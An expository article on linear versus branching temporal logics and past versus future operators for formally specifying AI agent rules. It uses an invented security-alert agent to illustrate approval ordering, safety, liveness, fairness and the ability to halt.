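# Temporal logics for specifying AI agent behaviour: linear or branching time, past or future operators

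## What does a temporal-logic specification of an agent say?

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements whose truth can change over time. They extend propositional logic, which has "not", "and", "or" and "if", with operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until", and they have exact rules for whether a formula is true of a given run of a system. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have used them to specify what a program must and must not do, in a form that another program can check. They also suit AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a sequence of actions, because many of the rules people want agents to follow are about order. For example, an agent must not transfer money without earlier approval, and every open ticket must eventually be closed.

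Anyone who writes such a rule decides whether to use linear or branching time, and whether to use future or past operators. A linear-time formula describes a single run as a sequence of steps, while a branching-time formula describes the tree of all the ways a run could continue. Future operators refer to later steps in a run, and past operators refer to earlier ones.

### Origins

Both choices predate their use in computing. The philosopher Arthur Prior began developing a "tense logic" in the early 1950s, motivated by questions about determinism and human freedom (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*, 1999). It had two operators for the past and two for the future, and at first it treated time as a line. In September 1958 Saul Kripke, then a high-school student in Omaha, wrote Prior a letter, quoted in Vardi's *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, arguing that time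 in an undetermined world should be pictured as a tree, because each moment has several possible successors and each of those has several more. Prior adopted the suggestion, and in 1968 Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" to the linear version.

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted tense logic to computing. He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and so never produce a final output to check. He kept only the operators "eventually" and "always". He dropped the past operators because he found the future ones "convenient and adequate" for his purpose, and the habit of omitting them lasted. By 1980 "next" and "until" had been added, giving LTL, linear temporal logic. Goranko (2009), in *Introduction to Temporal Logics for Specification and Verification*, credits the main branching-time logic, computation tree logic or CTL, to a 1981 paper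 by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson. The same paper helped to found model checking, the use of an algorithm to decide whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. In 1983 Emerson and Joseph Halpern introduced CTL*, a larger logic that contains both LTL and CTL.

### An agent, its traces and its tree

The running example is an invented agent that responds to security alerts on a company's network. At each step, it takes exactly one of six actions. It can *open* a ticket, *confirm* that an alert is genuine, *approve* (record a supervisor's consent to a disconnection), *isolate* the affected machine from the network, *close* the ticket, or *halt*.

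An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about one step of a run. Here there are six, one for each action, and *isolate* is true at a step exactly when the agent isolates a machine at that step. A rule can mention only what its propositions describe, so rules built from these six can't address whether the supervisor had the authority to consent or whether the agent isolated the right machine. Covering these would require further propositions and a way to find out whether they are true.

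A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, each with the propositions true at it. Positions count from 0. One trace of the agent is

open, confirm, approve, isolate, close, halt, halt, halt, …

The standard definitions take traces to be infinite, and Goranko gives the usual device for a run that stops, which is to repeat an idle last step forever. (Logs that simply break off need separate treatment.)

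A transition system is a model made of states, the possible moves between them, and the propositions true in each state. The example agent has six states, each named after the only proposition true in it, and starts in *open*.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| open | confirm |
| confirm | confirm, approve, close |
| approve | isolate |
| isolate | close |
| close | halt |
| halt | halt |

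From *confirm* the agent can check again, get approval, or dismiss the alert as a false alarm and close the ticket. Because checking again returns the agent to *confirm*, the system has infinitely many traces, including one where the agent opens a ticket and then checks forever.

The computation tree shows all possible continuations from a state. *Temporal Logics for Specification and Verification* (Goranko, 2009) builds it by starting from the root, adding a fresh copy of each possible next state as a child, and repeating this for every copy. For the agent, the root *open* has one child, *confirm*, which has three children (*confirm*, *approve* and *close*). The new *confirm* again has three children, and so on without end. Each branch of the tree is one path through the system.

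Each node of the tree represents a whole path from the root, so the same state can appear at many nodes. The agent's state *close* appears once below *isolate* and once below each *confirm*. The state *close* alone does not determine whether the system has isolated a machine, but the node does. Operators that look back make sense in the tree because it branches only towards the future, which gives each node a single past.

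### Operators that look forward and back

LTL formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and the temporal operators. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "isolate → …" is true at every step where the agent does something else. The truth of a temporal formula depends on the trace and on a position i in it. The table gives the conditions, where φ and ψ are any formulas and positions are numbered from 0. The conditions follow *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2021) and Goranko.

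| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next | φ is true at i + 1 |
| Fφ | eventually | φ is true at some j ≥ i |
| Gφ | always from now on | φ is true at every j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j |
| φ W ψ | until, or forever | φ U ψ is true at i, or Gφ is |
| Yφ | at the previous step | i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1 |
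| Oφ | at some step so far | φ is true at some j ≤ i |
| Hφ | at every step so far | φ is true at every j ≤ i |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some j ≤ i, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do.

"Until" and "since" have the same definition with the direction of time reversed. In both, ψ must hold at some step j, and φ must hold at every step from i to j, except that it need not hold at j. The step j may be i, in which case φ need not hold anywhere. The exception for j and the option of letting j equal i are both conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers usually prefer strict versions, in which j must come after i for "until" and before i for "since", while computer scientists allow j to equal i. The choice would matter for an agent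 that can take two actions in one step. An approval recorded in the same step as the isolation would be in time under the computing convention but too late under the strict one. If the agent takes only one action per step, both conventions give the same result for this rule.

"Until" (U) also requires its second condition to hold eventually, which everyday English often leaves out. Take the formula ¬isolate U approve, "no isolation until an approval", on the trace where the agent keeps checking forever. No approval ever comes, so there is no step j, and the formula is false even though the agent has isolated nothing. The weaker operator W removes this requirement, so ¬isolate W approve is true of the same trace. A rule meant only to forbid premature isolation therefore needs W.

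Past operators seldom stand alone because a formula is evaluated at position 0, where there is hardly any past. O approve is true there only if the first action is an approval. Rules about the past are therefore usually written inside a G, which evaluates them at every step of the trace. Cimatti and colleagues call a formula pure past if all its temporal operators are past operators. By this definition, isolate → O approve is pure past, but G(isolate → O approve) is not, because G is a future operator.

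A stricter rule shows how an evaluation goes. Suppose the agent handles one incident after another, and an approval should lapse when the agent closes the ticket. Then every isolation should have an approval behind it with no closing of a ticket since:

G(isolate → (¬close S approve))

One possible trace is approve, close, open, isolate, halt, with *halt* repeating from then on. The agent got consent for one incident, closed that ticket, opened another, and relied on the old consent to isolate a machine. We evaluate the formula on this trace from the inside out.

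| Position | Action | ¬close S approve | isolate → (¬close S approve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve | true | true |
| 1 | close | false | true |
| 2 | open | false | true |
| 3 | isolate | false | false |
| 4 | halt | false | true |

At position 0 the approval occurs, so j = 0 works and there are no later steps to check. There is no other approval in the trace, and the closing at position 1 comes after it, so "since" fails from position 1 onwards. The implication is still true at positions 1, 2 and 4, because the agent isolates nothing there. At position 3 the agent does isolate, so the entry in the last column is false. G requires every entry in that column to be true, so the formula is false at position 0 and the trace violates the rule. The trace does satisfy the looser G(isolate → O approve), because O requires only that an approval has occurred by position 3, regardless of the closing.

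### Path quantifiers

Branching-time formulas in CTL and CTL* refer to several continuations at once by using two path quantifiers, A ("on every continuation") and E ("on some continuation"). At the root of the agent's tree, EF isolate is true because some continuation includes an isolation, but AF isolate is false because the agent may dismiss the alert instead.

In CTL, every temporal operator must come directly after its own path quantifier, so the two always occur in pairs such as AG, EF or AX. AF AG halt follows this rule, but A(F G halt) breaks it because the G has no quantifier of its own. The second formula belongs to CTL*, where quantifiers and operators combine freely. Inserting the missing A can change a formula's meaning, which is one way the expressive powers of LTL and CTL differ.

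In CTL, "until" (U) is usually the basic two-place operator, and A[φ W ψ] is an abbreviation for ¬E[¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)]. A[¬isolate W approve] therefore means "there is no continuation on which the agent isolates a machine with no approval up to that point".

### One requirement, three formulas

The rule that recurs most in this example is "no isolation without an earlier approval". Here it is in three versions:

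1. ¬isolate W approve (linear time, future operator)
2. G(isolate → O approve) (linear time, past operator)
3. A[¬isolate W approve] (branching time, future operator)

All three formulas are true on the agent's transition system, because the only move into *isolate* comes from *approve*. If a fault adds a move from *confirm* straight to *isolate*, the system gains the trace open, confirm, isolate, close, halt, …, and all three formulas become false. The linear future formula fails because the isolation at position 2 comes before any approval. The past formula fails because there is no approval before position 2. The branching formula fails because the tree now has a branch with an isolation before any approval.

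The agreement does not depend on the details of this agent. The linear formula ¬isolate W approve, evaluated at position 0, means that no isolation comes before the first approval on the trace, or that there is no isolation at all if there is no approval. The other linear formula, G(isolate → O approve), means that each isolation has some approval at or before it. Both express the same condition, the first from the start of the trace and the second from each isolation.

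The first and third formulas are equivalent because a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do, and the A in front of the CTL formula quantifies over exactly those traces from the starting state. The brackets contain no other temporal operator, so the CTL formula needs no further quantifier that could make it differ from the LTL one.

Changing the direction of the operators left the shape of time alone, and changing the shape of time left the direction alone. The fourth combination exists too:

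| | Future operators | Past operators |
|---|---|---|
| Linear time | ¬isolate W approve | G(isolate → O approve) |
| Branching time | A[¬isolate W approve] | AG(isolate → O approve) |

The formula in the last cell goes beyond plain CTL, which has no past operators, but Goranko lists CTL with past among the extensions that logicians have studied. The choice between linear and branching time is therefore separate from the choice between past and future operators, and an argument about the first has no bearing on the second.

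The two linear formulas agree at position 0 but can disagree later, which matters when building larger rules out of smaller ones. On the trace approve, confirm, isolate, halt, … both are true at position 0. At position 1 the past formula is still true, because an approval occurred at position 0. The future formula is false there, because an isolation is still to come but no approval is. Goranko calls formulas that agree at position 0 initially equivalent, and notes that for formulas with only future operators this is the same as agreeing at every position. This no longer holds when formulas can include past operators.

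Adding an extra G ("always") for emphasis does not change the meaning of the past formula, but it turns the future formula from an approval rule into a ban on isolation. The new formula, G(¬isolate W approve), requires ¬isolate W approve to hold at every step, including any step at which the agent isolates a machine. At such a step *isolate* is true and, with one action per step, *approve* is false, so the formula fails.

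### Safety and liveness

The approval rule is a safety property, which means that any violation shows after finitely many steps of the run. In Cimatti and colleagues' definition, whenever a trace violates a safety property, there is a position i such that every trace with the same steps up to i also violates it. In the faulty agent's trace, i is 2, because the agent has by then isolated a machine without approval and no later action can undo the violation.

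A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can violate it. "Whenever the agent opens a ticket, it eventually closes one" is an example:

G(open → F close)

The original agent, without the added fault, violates this formula on the trace where it opens a ticket and then checks the alert forever. No finite part of that trace is a violation, because the next action could always be to close the ticket. An auditor with a log of the run can therefore prove that the agent isolated a machine too early, but can never prove from the log alone that it will leave a ticket open forever. Requiring the agent to close the ticket within twenty steps turns this liveness property into a safety property, because the log will show by the twentieth step whether the agent has complied.

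Some formulas combine safety and liveness. For example, ¬isolate U approve is equivalent to (¬isolate W approve) ∧ F approve, where the first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar formula, in which an alarm stays on until the system reaches a safe state, as a combination of the two. Vardi classifies a formula of the same pattern, in which a request persists until it is granted, as liveness. Since the labels are used more loosely in practice than their definitions allow, it is safer to split such a formula into its parts.

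Safety properties are also closely tied to past operators. Cimatti and colleagues use a theorem by Chang and others, which states that LTL can express a safety property exactly when some formula Gα expresses it, where α is pure past. The rule G(isolate → O approve) already has that form. Every other safety rule in LTL can be written that way too, though the result may be long or hard to read.

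## What can linear time and branching time each say that the other cannot?

The approval rule can be written in both LTL and CTL, but some requirements can be written in only one of them. A failed attempt to translate a requirement doesn't prove that no translation exists, because each logic has infinitely many formulas and an untried one might work.

An LTL formula and a CTL formula are equivalent if exactly the same transition systems satisfy them. To prove that a formula has no equivalent in the other logic, one therefore builds small systems and compares which formulas hold in each.

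### Keeping halt within reach

A security team may want a guarantee that the agent never enters a state from which it cannot stop. The CTL formula is AG EF *halt*. AG covers every state the agent can reach, and EF requires that some continuation from that state leads to *halt*, though the agent need not follow it.

A simplified agent has two states. It starts in *confirm*, where it can either check the alert again or move to *halt*, and it never leaves *halt*. This system satisfies AG EF halt, because the move to *halt* is available at every check, even on the trace where the agent never makes it. Deleting the move from *confirm* to *halt* leaves only the trace confirm, confirm, confirm, …, and makes AG EF halt false.

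Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF halt. The original system satisfies AG EF halt, so it would also satisfy φ, and φ would be true of all its traces, including the one where the agent checks forever. That is the only trace of the reduced system, so the reduced system would satisfy φ too. But the reduced system doesn't satisfy AG EF halt, so the two formulas are not equivalent. Since φ could be any LTL formula, no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF halt.

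*"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) uses a two-state system to show that EF p has no LTL equivalent. *Model Checking Lecture #10* (Katoen, 2019) proves the same of AG EF p by deleting a state. The underlying observation, from *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Lamport, 1980), is that a linear-time formula that is true of a system stays true when the system loses some of its runs. An LTL specification therefore can't require a designer to keep an option available, since removing the option never violates the specification.

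A bare possibility such as EF isolate is true exactly when the system does not satisfy the LTL formula G ¬isolate, so one can check that formula and invert the answer. Inverting doesn't help with AG EF halt because, by the same argument as before, its negation has no LTL equivalent either. The negation is EF AG ¬halt, "the agent can get into a state from which it can never halt". It is true of an agent that can move from its starting state either to *halt* or to a trap where it repeats the same check forever. Removing the move into the trap makes the negation false, although every remaining trace was there before.

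### Settling down for good

The standard example in the other direction is FG p, "from some point on, p is always true". Let p be ¬isolate. The formula then requires that the agent eventually stops isolating machines for good. The obvious CTL candidate is AF AG ¬isolate, with an A inserted before each operator. A system with three states separates the two:

| State | ¬isolate | Possible next states |
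|---|---|---|
| confirm (start) | true | confirm, isolate |
| isolate | false | halt |
| halt | true | halt |

On one trace the agent checks forever and never isolates anything. On every other trace it isolates one machine and then halts. All of these traces satisfy FG ¬isolate, which concerns only what the agent does. AF AG ¬isolate also concerns what the agent is still able to do, because it requires every path to reach a state from which no isolation is possible. The path that stays in *confirm* violates this requirement, since the agent could still move to *isolate* at any step.

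This example rules out only one candidate translation of FG ¬isolate, so it doesn't prove that the property is inexpressible in CTL. A different CTL formula can succeed where the obvious one fails, as happens with FX close, "the agent closes the ticket at some later step". Inserting the quantifiers gives AF AX close. Suppose the agent opens a ticket, checks the alert once, and then either closes the ticket or gets approval, isolates the machine and closes the ticket. Every trace satisfies FX close. But AF AX close is false, because no state on the path open, confirm, close, halt, … must be followed by *close*. After *confirm*, the agent could have sought approval instead. The correct translation swaps the operators, giving AX AF close.

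To rule out all CTL formulas for FG ¬isolate, Emerson and Halpern argue by the length of the formula. For each number n, they build two systems that differ in a single move. In terms of the agent:

- The *chain* has n rounds. Each round is an *isolate* state followed by a *confirm* state, where the agent can stay as long as it likes before starting the next round. After the last round it stays in *confirm* forever.
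- The *loop* is the same system with one extra move, from the first *confirm* state back to the first *isolate* state.

In the chain, the agent isolates at most n machines, so FG ¬isolate is true. In the loop, it can repeat the first round forever and isolate machines infinitely often, so FG ¬isolate is false. The proof shows that no CTL formula of length n or less has different truth values at the starting states of the two systems.

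The proof begins with the chain alone. A CTL formula can distinguish how many rounds are left only by nesting operators. For example, EF(isolate ∧ EX EF isolate) is true if at least two isolations are still possible, and requiring a third takes another layer of nesting. A formula of length k therefore has the same truth value at every *isolate* state with k or more rounds left, and likewise at every such *confirm* state. Emerson and Halpern prove this by induction on k.

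The extra move in the loop leads to an *isolate* state with all n rounds left. From the first *confirm* state, the chain already has a move to an *isolate* state with n − 1 rounds left. The parts of a formula of length n are shorter than n, too short to distinguish these two states, so the extra move doesn't change whether the formula is true. A second induction makes this precise.

Now suppose that a CTL formula were equivalent to FG ¬isolate. It would have some length n, and it would have to be true of the chain with n rounds and false of the corresponding loop. No formula of that length can be both. A longer CTL formula can separate any particular chain from its loop, but no single formula works for every n. (Emerson and Halpern state the theorem for "on some path, p infinitely often", the negation of FG ¬p. CTL allows negation, so the two statements stand or fall together.)

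*From Linear Time to Branching Time* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2005) reaches the same result by another route, using deterministic Büchi automata. These are finite-state machines that read an infinite trace, have exactly one possible move at each step, and accept the trace if they visit an accepting state infinitely often. Every CTL formula can be translated into the alternation-free μ-calculus, a somewhat more expressive branching-time logic. Kupferman and Vardi prove that this logic can express a linear-time property exactly when some deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it.

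No such automaton recognises FG p. If one did, it would eventually visit an accepting state while reading steps where p is true, since a trace that continues this way satisfies FG p. This would still hold after a step where p is false, so a trace could repeatedly include one such step followed by enough steps where p is true for the automaton to visit an accepting state again. The automaton would accept this trace, which violates FG p because p is false infinitely often.

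CTL cannot express even some properties that a trace satisfies within finitely many steps. For example, the LTL formula F(confirm ∧ X confirm), "at some point the agent checks twice in a row", has no CTL equivalent. A deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this property, which shows that passing Kupferman and Vardi's test, though necessary for a CTL equivalent, is not sufficient. CTL can express the corresponding prohibition, "never twice in a row", as AG(confirm → AX ¬confirm).

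### Fairness

The original agent violates G(open → F close) because it can check an alert forever. Its designer may object that this trace is unrealistic: closing the ticket is an option at every check, and sooner or later the agent will take it. A fairness condition makes such an assumption explicit. Strong fairness has the form

GF enabled → GF taken

where GF means "infinitely often". If an action is available infinitely often, the agent takes it infinitely often. For the example, let *enabled* be *confirm*, since the agent can close the ticket whenever it is in that state, and let *taken* be *close*. The trace that checks forever violates the condition. All other traces contain only finitely many checks and so satisfy it automatically. As those traces all reach *close*, the agent satisfies the LTL formula

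(GF confirm → GF close) → G(open → F close)

Weak fairness, FG enabled → GF taken, applies only to actions that stay continuously available from some point on. It would be enough here, because the agent that checks forever never leaves *confirm*. Weak and strong fairness differ when an action is available only intermittently. If a supervisor is reachable only at every other step, weak fairness allows the agent to keep checking forever without getting approval, while strong fairness rules this out. Lamport draws a similar distinction for processes waiting their turn to run, and adds a third condition, "short-term fairness", which limits how many steps a process can wait.

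CTL cannot express strong fairness because it cannot express FG p. If a CTL formula did express strong fairness, we could replace *taken* with "false" throughout. GF taken would then be false, reducing the condition to "not infinitely often enabled", which is FG ¬enabled. The new formula would still be in CTL, contradicting the result for FG p.

In a course handout, Kfoury (2018) sums up the comparison by stating that LTL cannot express possibility and CTL cannot express fairness. The claim about CTL needs qualifying, because CTL can express weak fairness as a requirement. Weak fairness is equivalent to GF(¬enabled ∨ taken), and Katoen notes that GF p is equivalent to AG AF p, so the CTL formula is AG AF(¬enabled ∨ taken).

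In general, though, CTL cannot make a requirement conditional on even weak fairness. For example, GF p → F q has no CTL equivalent, because replacing q with "false" gives FG ¬p, which CTL cannot express. Tools that check CTL commonly let the user supply fairness conditions separately from the formula, and then let A and E range over fair continuations only.

### Same traces, different choices

Two agents can have exactly the same traces and still differ in when they make their choices. Consider one agent that decides after checking an alert and another that decides before:

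- The *late decider* moves from *open* to a single *confirm* state. From there it can either get approval and isolate the machine, or close the ticket.
- The *early decider* has two *confirm* states and picks one of them when it leaves *open*. One leads only to approval and isolation, and the other leads only to closing the ticket.

Both *confirm* states of the early decider carry the same proposition, so each agent has the same two traces:

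open, confirm, approve, isolate, close, halt, halt, …

open, confirm, close, halt, halt, …

Every LTL formula therefore gives the same verdict on both agents. Past operators don't change this, because they look back along the same trace. The CTL formula

AG(confirm → (EX approve ∧ EX close))

is true of the late decider and false of the early one. The computation tree of the late decider has one *confirm* node with two children, while the tree of the early decider has two *confirm* nodes with one child each. Path quantifiers are sensitive to this difference because they apply at a node and range over the continuations from there.

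The difference matters in practice because the early decider has already settled what to do when it checks the alert, so the check cannot influence the outcome. No collection of logs containing only these six actions would reveal this. If the logs also recorded the agent's plan at the *confirm* step, the traces would differ, and an LTL formula that mentions the plan could distinguish the agents. Whether two agents have the same traces therefore depends on which propositions the specifier chooses.

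Emerson and Halpern give an example from ordinary computing, in which several processes serve terminals and take turns using a shared resource. A process waiting for a keystroke may wait forever, or may receive one and request the resource, and a correct design has to allow both. The closest linear-time formula requires that on every path the process either waits forever or eventually makes a request. A design in which the process always makes a request also satisfies this formula, even though waiting forever is then impossible. Emerson and Halpern call this a "degenerate" model and rule it out by also requiring that there be a path where the process waits forever and a path where it makes a request.

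Two systems with different diagrams can still satisfy the same CTL formulas. For finite systems, this happens exactly when they are bisimilar, meaning that one can pair up their states, starting with the initial ones, so that paired states match. Two states match if they have the same propositions and every move from either one has a corresponding move from the other, with the resulting states also paired. The late and early deciders are not bisimilar because the late decider's *confirm* state has moves to both *approve* and *close*, while each of the early decider's *confirm* states lacks one of these moves.

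### Translating between LTL and CTL

One can test whether a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent by deleting all its path quantifiers and checking whether the resulting LTL formula is equivalent to the original. If it is not, the original has no LTL equivalent, as Clarke and Draghicescu (1989) proved in *Expressibility results for linear-time and branching-time logics*.

The reason is that A and E mean the same thing in a system with only one path, so a CTL formula agrees with its quantifier-free version on any such system. If the CTL formula is equivalent to some LTL formula ψ, then ψ also agrees with the quantifier-free version on every one-path system. Finite one-path systems produce all the traces that eventually repeat a fixed cycle, so the two LTL formulas agree on all of these traces. Two LTL formulas that do so agree on every trace, so ψ and the quantifier-free version are equivalent.

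Here is the test on two formulas:

| CTL formula | Without path quantifiers | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| AG(open → AF close) | G(open → F close) | yes |
| AF AG ¬isolate | FG ¬isolate | no |

Both versions of the ticket formula require that every path through an *open* state later reaches a *close* state, so LTL can express the CTL formula. The two versions of the isolation formula are not equivalent, because the three-state system satisfies the version without quantifiers but not the original. This proves that LTL cannot express AF AG ¬isolate, since the test leaves FG ¬isolate as the only candidate, but the same system does not prove that CTL cannot express FG ¬isolate.

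No comparably simple test exists for translating LTL into CTL. Inserting an A before each operator gives a candidate, but the candidate can fail even when another formula works, as with FX close. *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL* (Boker and Shaulian, 2018) traces the search for a general method back to the 1980s. In 2000, Monika Maidl characterised the LTL formulas that have an equivalent in CTL without E, and in 2008 Mikołaj Bojańczyk found an algorithm for deciding whether a formula meets her condition. He also showed that her condition misses some linear-time properties whose CTL equivalents must use E, even though LTL quantifies over all traces. Boker and Shaulian added further necessary conditions and sufficient conditions, but none that is both. They also refuted a criterion that Clarke and Draghicescu had conjectured thirty years earlier.

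Boker and Shaulian locate the difficulty at nodes where the tree splits. In the earlier example, "the agent checks twice in a row", the tree can split after one check. The branches where the agent checks again have then met the requirement, while the others still need two checks in a row. The same split can recur at any number of later nodes, and a CTL formula of fixed length cannot cover them all.

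A past operator removes this difficulty. Two consecutive confirmations can be detected at the second by looking back one step, so F(confirm ∧ X confirm) is equivalent to F(confirm ∧ Y confirm), where Y means "at the previous step". CTL with past operators can express this as AF(confirm ∧ Y confirm). Y needs no path quantifier because each node has only one past. *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (2026) shows that an LTL formula has an equivalent in CTL with past exactly when a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises the property, and that an algorithm can decide whether this is so. No such automaton recognises FG p, so CTL cannot express it even with past operators.

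The question was still open for plain CTL when that result appeared in June 2026, but it had narrowed to when one can eliminate the past operators from a CTL formula.

### CTL*, which contains both

CTL* removes the rule that each temporal operator needs its own path quantifier. It has two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false at a state, and path formulas are true or false of a path. The definition builds them up together:

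- Atomic propositions are state formulas, and so are combinations of state formulas with "not", "and" and "or".
- If φ is a path formula, then Aφ and Eφ are state formulas.
- Every state formula is also a path formula, which is true of a path if it is true at the path's first state.
- Combinations of path formulas with "not", "and", "or", X and U are path formulas. F, G and W are abbreviations, as before.

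An LTL formula φ is a path formula without path quantifiers, and putting an A in front of it gives a CTL* formula that is true of exactly the same systems. CTL is the part of CTL* where every X, F, G, U or W comes directly after an A or E. In A FG ¬isolate, F and G apply along the same path, whereas in AF AG ¬isolate the second A requires G ¬isolate to hold on every path from the state reached by F.

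CTL* can also express requirements that neither of the smaller logics can. Katoen gives an example that joins a formula of the form A FG a to one of the form AG EF b with "or". Joining them with "and" works too and suits the agent better:

A FG ¬isolate ∧ AG EF halt

The CTL* formula A FG ¬*isolate* ∧ AG EF *halt* requires the agent eventually to stop isolating machines for good and always to be able to halt. Neither CTL nor LTL can express it. If CTL could, replacing *halt* with "true" would give a CTL formula for FG ¬*isolate*, and no such formula exists. If LTL could, replacing *isolate* with "false" would give an LTL formula for AG EF *halt*, which does not exist either.

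Not all of the freedom in CTL* adds expressive power. Katoen notes that allowing "and", "or" and "not" between a quantifier and its temporal operators leaves CTL exactly as expressive as before, though the formulas can be much shorter. For instance, E(F isolate ∧ F close) requires a single continuation that contains both actions. CTL can express this by covering the two possible orders:

EF(isolate ∧ EF close) ∨ EF(close ∧ EF isolate)

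CTL* gets its additional power from nesting temporal operators under one quantifier, as in A FG p. CTL can still separate any two finite systems that CTL* can. But a single CTL* formula can separate infinite families of systems that no single CTL formula can, such as the chains from the loops.

### The dispute over "sometimes" and "not never"

The comparison between linear and branching time began as an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding. In a later note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, Lamport recalls a seminar around 1978 on the temporal logic that Pnueli had just introduced, where people kept confusing the meanings of "always". In everyday speech, "it doesn't always rain" means the rain eventually stops. When programmers say a program doesn't always give the right answer, they mean it might give a wrong one, even if it never does on a particular run.

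Lamport's 1980 paper gave the same temporal formulas two interpretations, one linear and one branching. Under the linear interpretation, a formula is about the one future that will actually occur. Something either happens in that future or never does, so "sometime" and "not never" are equivalent. Under the branching interpretation, a formula is about all possible futures. "Sometime p" means AF p, that p happens in every future, and "not never p" means EF p, that p happens in at least one. Lamport proved that linear time could not express EF p, and that the branching interpretation, which had only AF and AG as basic operators, could not express FG p.

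Lamport concluded that branching time suited nondeterministic algorithms, which explore all alternatives and succeed if any of them does. He preferred linear time for concurrent programs, whose components run at the same time, because only one of the possible orders of events takes place. He also argued that proofs about concurrent programs often depend on strong fairness, which the branching logic could not express. These proofs also often work by assuming that p never happens and deriving a contradiction. This relies on the principle that p either happens eventually or never happens, which was not valid under the branching interpretation.

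Emerson and Halpern accepted that Lamport's theorems followed from his definitions, but they objected to the definitions and to the conclusions. One objection concerned which sets of runs count as a system. Lamport wanted the future to depend only on the current state, so he required that removing the first state of a run leaves another possible run. Emerson and Halpern pointed out that this isn't enough. If two runs pass through the same state, it should also be possible to follow one up to that state and the other from there on. The systems in Lamport's proof about EF p lack this property. One, for example, has a run that stays in a state q forever and another that leaves q after one step, but none that leaves q after two.

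Lamport's proof about FG p had a different problem. It used a system in which every run eventually settles into p but can take arbitrarily long. In a transition system, if the agent can always delay for one more step, it can also delay forever, so a set of runs like Lamport's would have to include one that never settles. Emerson and Halpern proved both of his results again for ordinary transition systems, which are the models people actually check. The edge-deletion argument and the chains and loops come from their proofs.

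Emerson and Halpern also found Lamport's notion of equivalence too coarse. Lamport compared formulas by whether they were true at every state of a system. The formula ¬p ∧ AF p, which means "p is false now but will become true", can be true at a particular state, but it can't be true at every state, because p would then never become true. Lamport's definition therefore made it equivalent to "false". Emerson and Halpern instead compared formulas state by state, after putting an A in front of each linear-time formula.

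Emerson and Halpern disagreed mainly with Lamport's verdict on branching time in general. His fairness argument worked only against a branching logic with very few operators. In CTL*, one can put an A in front of the linear-time condition. His argument about proofs depended on mistranslating the principle "p eventually happens or never does" as AF p ∨ AG ¬p, which requires that p eventually happens in every future or never happens in any. The correct version is A(F p ∨ G ¬p), which is true of every system. Emerson and Halpern attributed the mistake to using one notation for both interpretations, a problem that explicit path quantifiers avoid.

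Their conclusion was more moderate than his. They considered linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, where the aim is to show that every run behaves correctly. They preferred branching time when a specification must guarantee that alternatives exist, especially if a tool will construct a program automatically from it. They also argued that model checking takes less computation with branching time, an advantage that Vardi later disputed.

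One of Lamport's objections still applies to CTL*. He foresaw that someone could build a logic containing both of his logics, but he rejected the idea that more expressive power makes a logic better. He thought the ideal logic could express every relevant property of a system and no irrelevant ones. Emerson and Halpern came close to agreeing when they recommended using whichever part of CTL* suits the application. But they disagreed with Lamport about whether the existence of alternative runs is ever a relevant property of a concurrent program, and Lamport still maintained in a later note that Pnueli chose the right kind of logic.

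## Which requirements on an agent need branching time, and which need something else?

Most rules for agents restrict what may happen on each run, and linear time is enough for those. But LTL cannot express a requirement that an agent could break just by losing an option, because removing possible runs never makes a true LTL formula false.

The table applies the test to the running example, with one extra action, *reconnect*, which puts an isolated machine back on the network.

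| Requirement | Formula | Can losing an option break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never isolate at two steps in a row | G(isolate → X ¬isolate) | no |
| Ordering: no isolation before an approval | ¬isolate W approve | no |
| Obligation: every open ticket is eventually closed | G(open → F close) | no |
| The agent can always still halt | AG EF halt | yes |
| Every isolation can still be undone | AG(isolate → EF reconnect) | yes |
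| At every check, approval is still obtainable | AG(confirm → EF approve) | yes |

The first three rows resemble the headings in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which sorts rules for a security-operations agent into temporal ordering, liveness and global safety.

The English wording of a requirement is a poor guide to the last column. "The operator must be able to halt the agent" sounds like a statement about options, but its author may mean that the agent obeys an order to stop. If the proposition *stop* represents that order, the linear formula G(stop → F halt) expresses this meaning. An agent with no stop button also satisfies the formula, because *stop* is never true, so anyone who uses the linear version should also check that an order to stop is possible in the model.

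### Checking that something can happen

Lamport doubted that knowing what might happen in a system reveals much about it. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, he asks what good it does to know that a letter might appear on the screen after a user presses its key. But he thought possibilities were useful for testing a mathematical model of a system. In a note on the paper, he explains that a cash machine's specification need not guarantee that a user can press a button, but if nobody can press the button in the model, the model is wrong.

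The formal-methods consultant Hillel Wayne describes the same use in *Proving What's Possible* (Computer Things, 2026). A model checker may confirm that a worker in the "Retry" state always leaves it, even though the worker can never enter that state. Similarly, the approval rule is true of an agent that can't isolate anything. Checking that EF isolate is true rules this out.

With a tool that handles only linear time, one can show that isolation is possible by trying to verify G ¬isolate and getting a counterexample. On the running agent, the counterexample is the run open, confirm, approve, isolate, and so on. Wayne relies on this trick because the two specification languages he mainly uses, Alloy and TLA+, have no built-in operator for possibility. He also notes that if a system has several starting states, the counterexample doesn't show that isolation is possible from all of them, because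 G ¬isolate fails if even one leads to an isolation.

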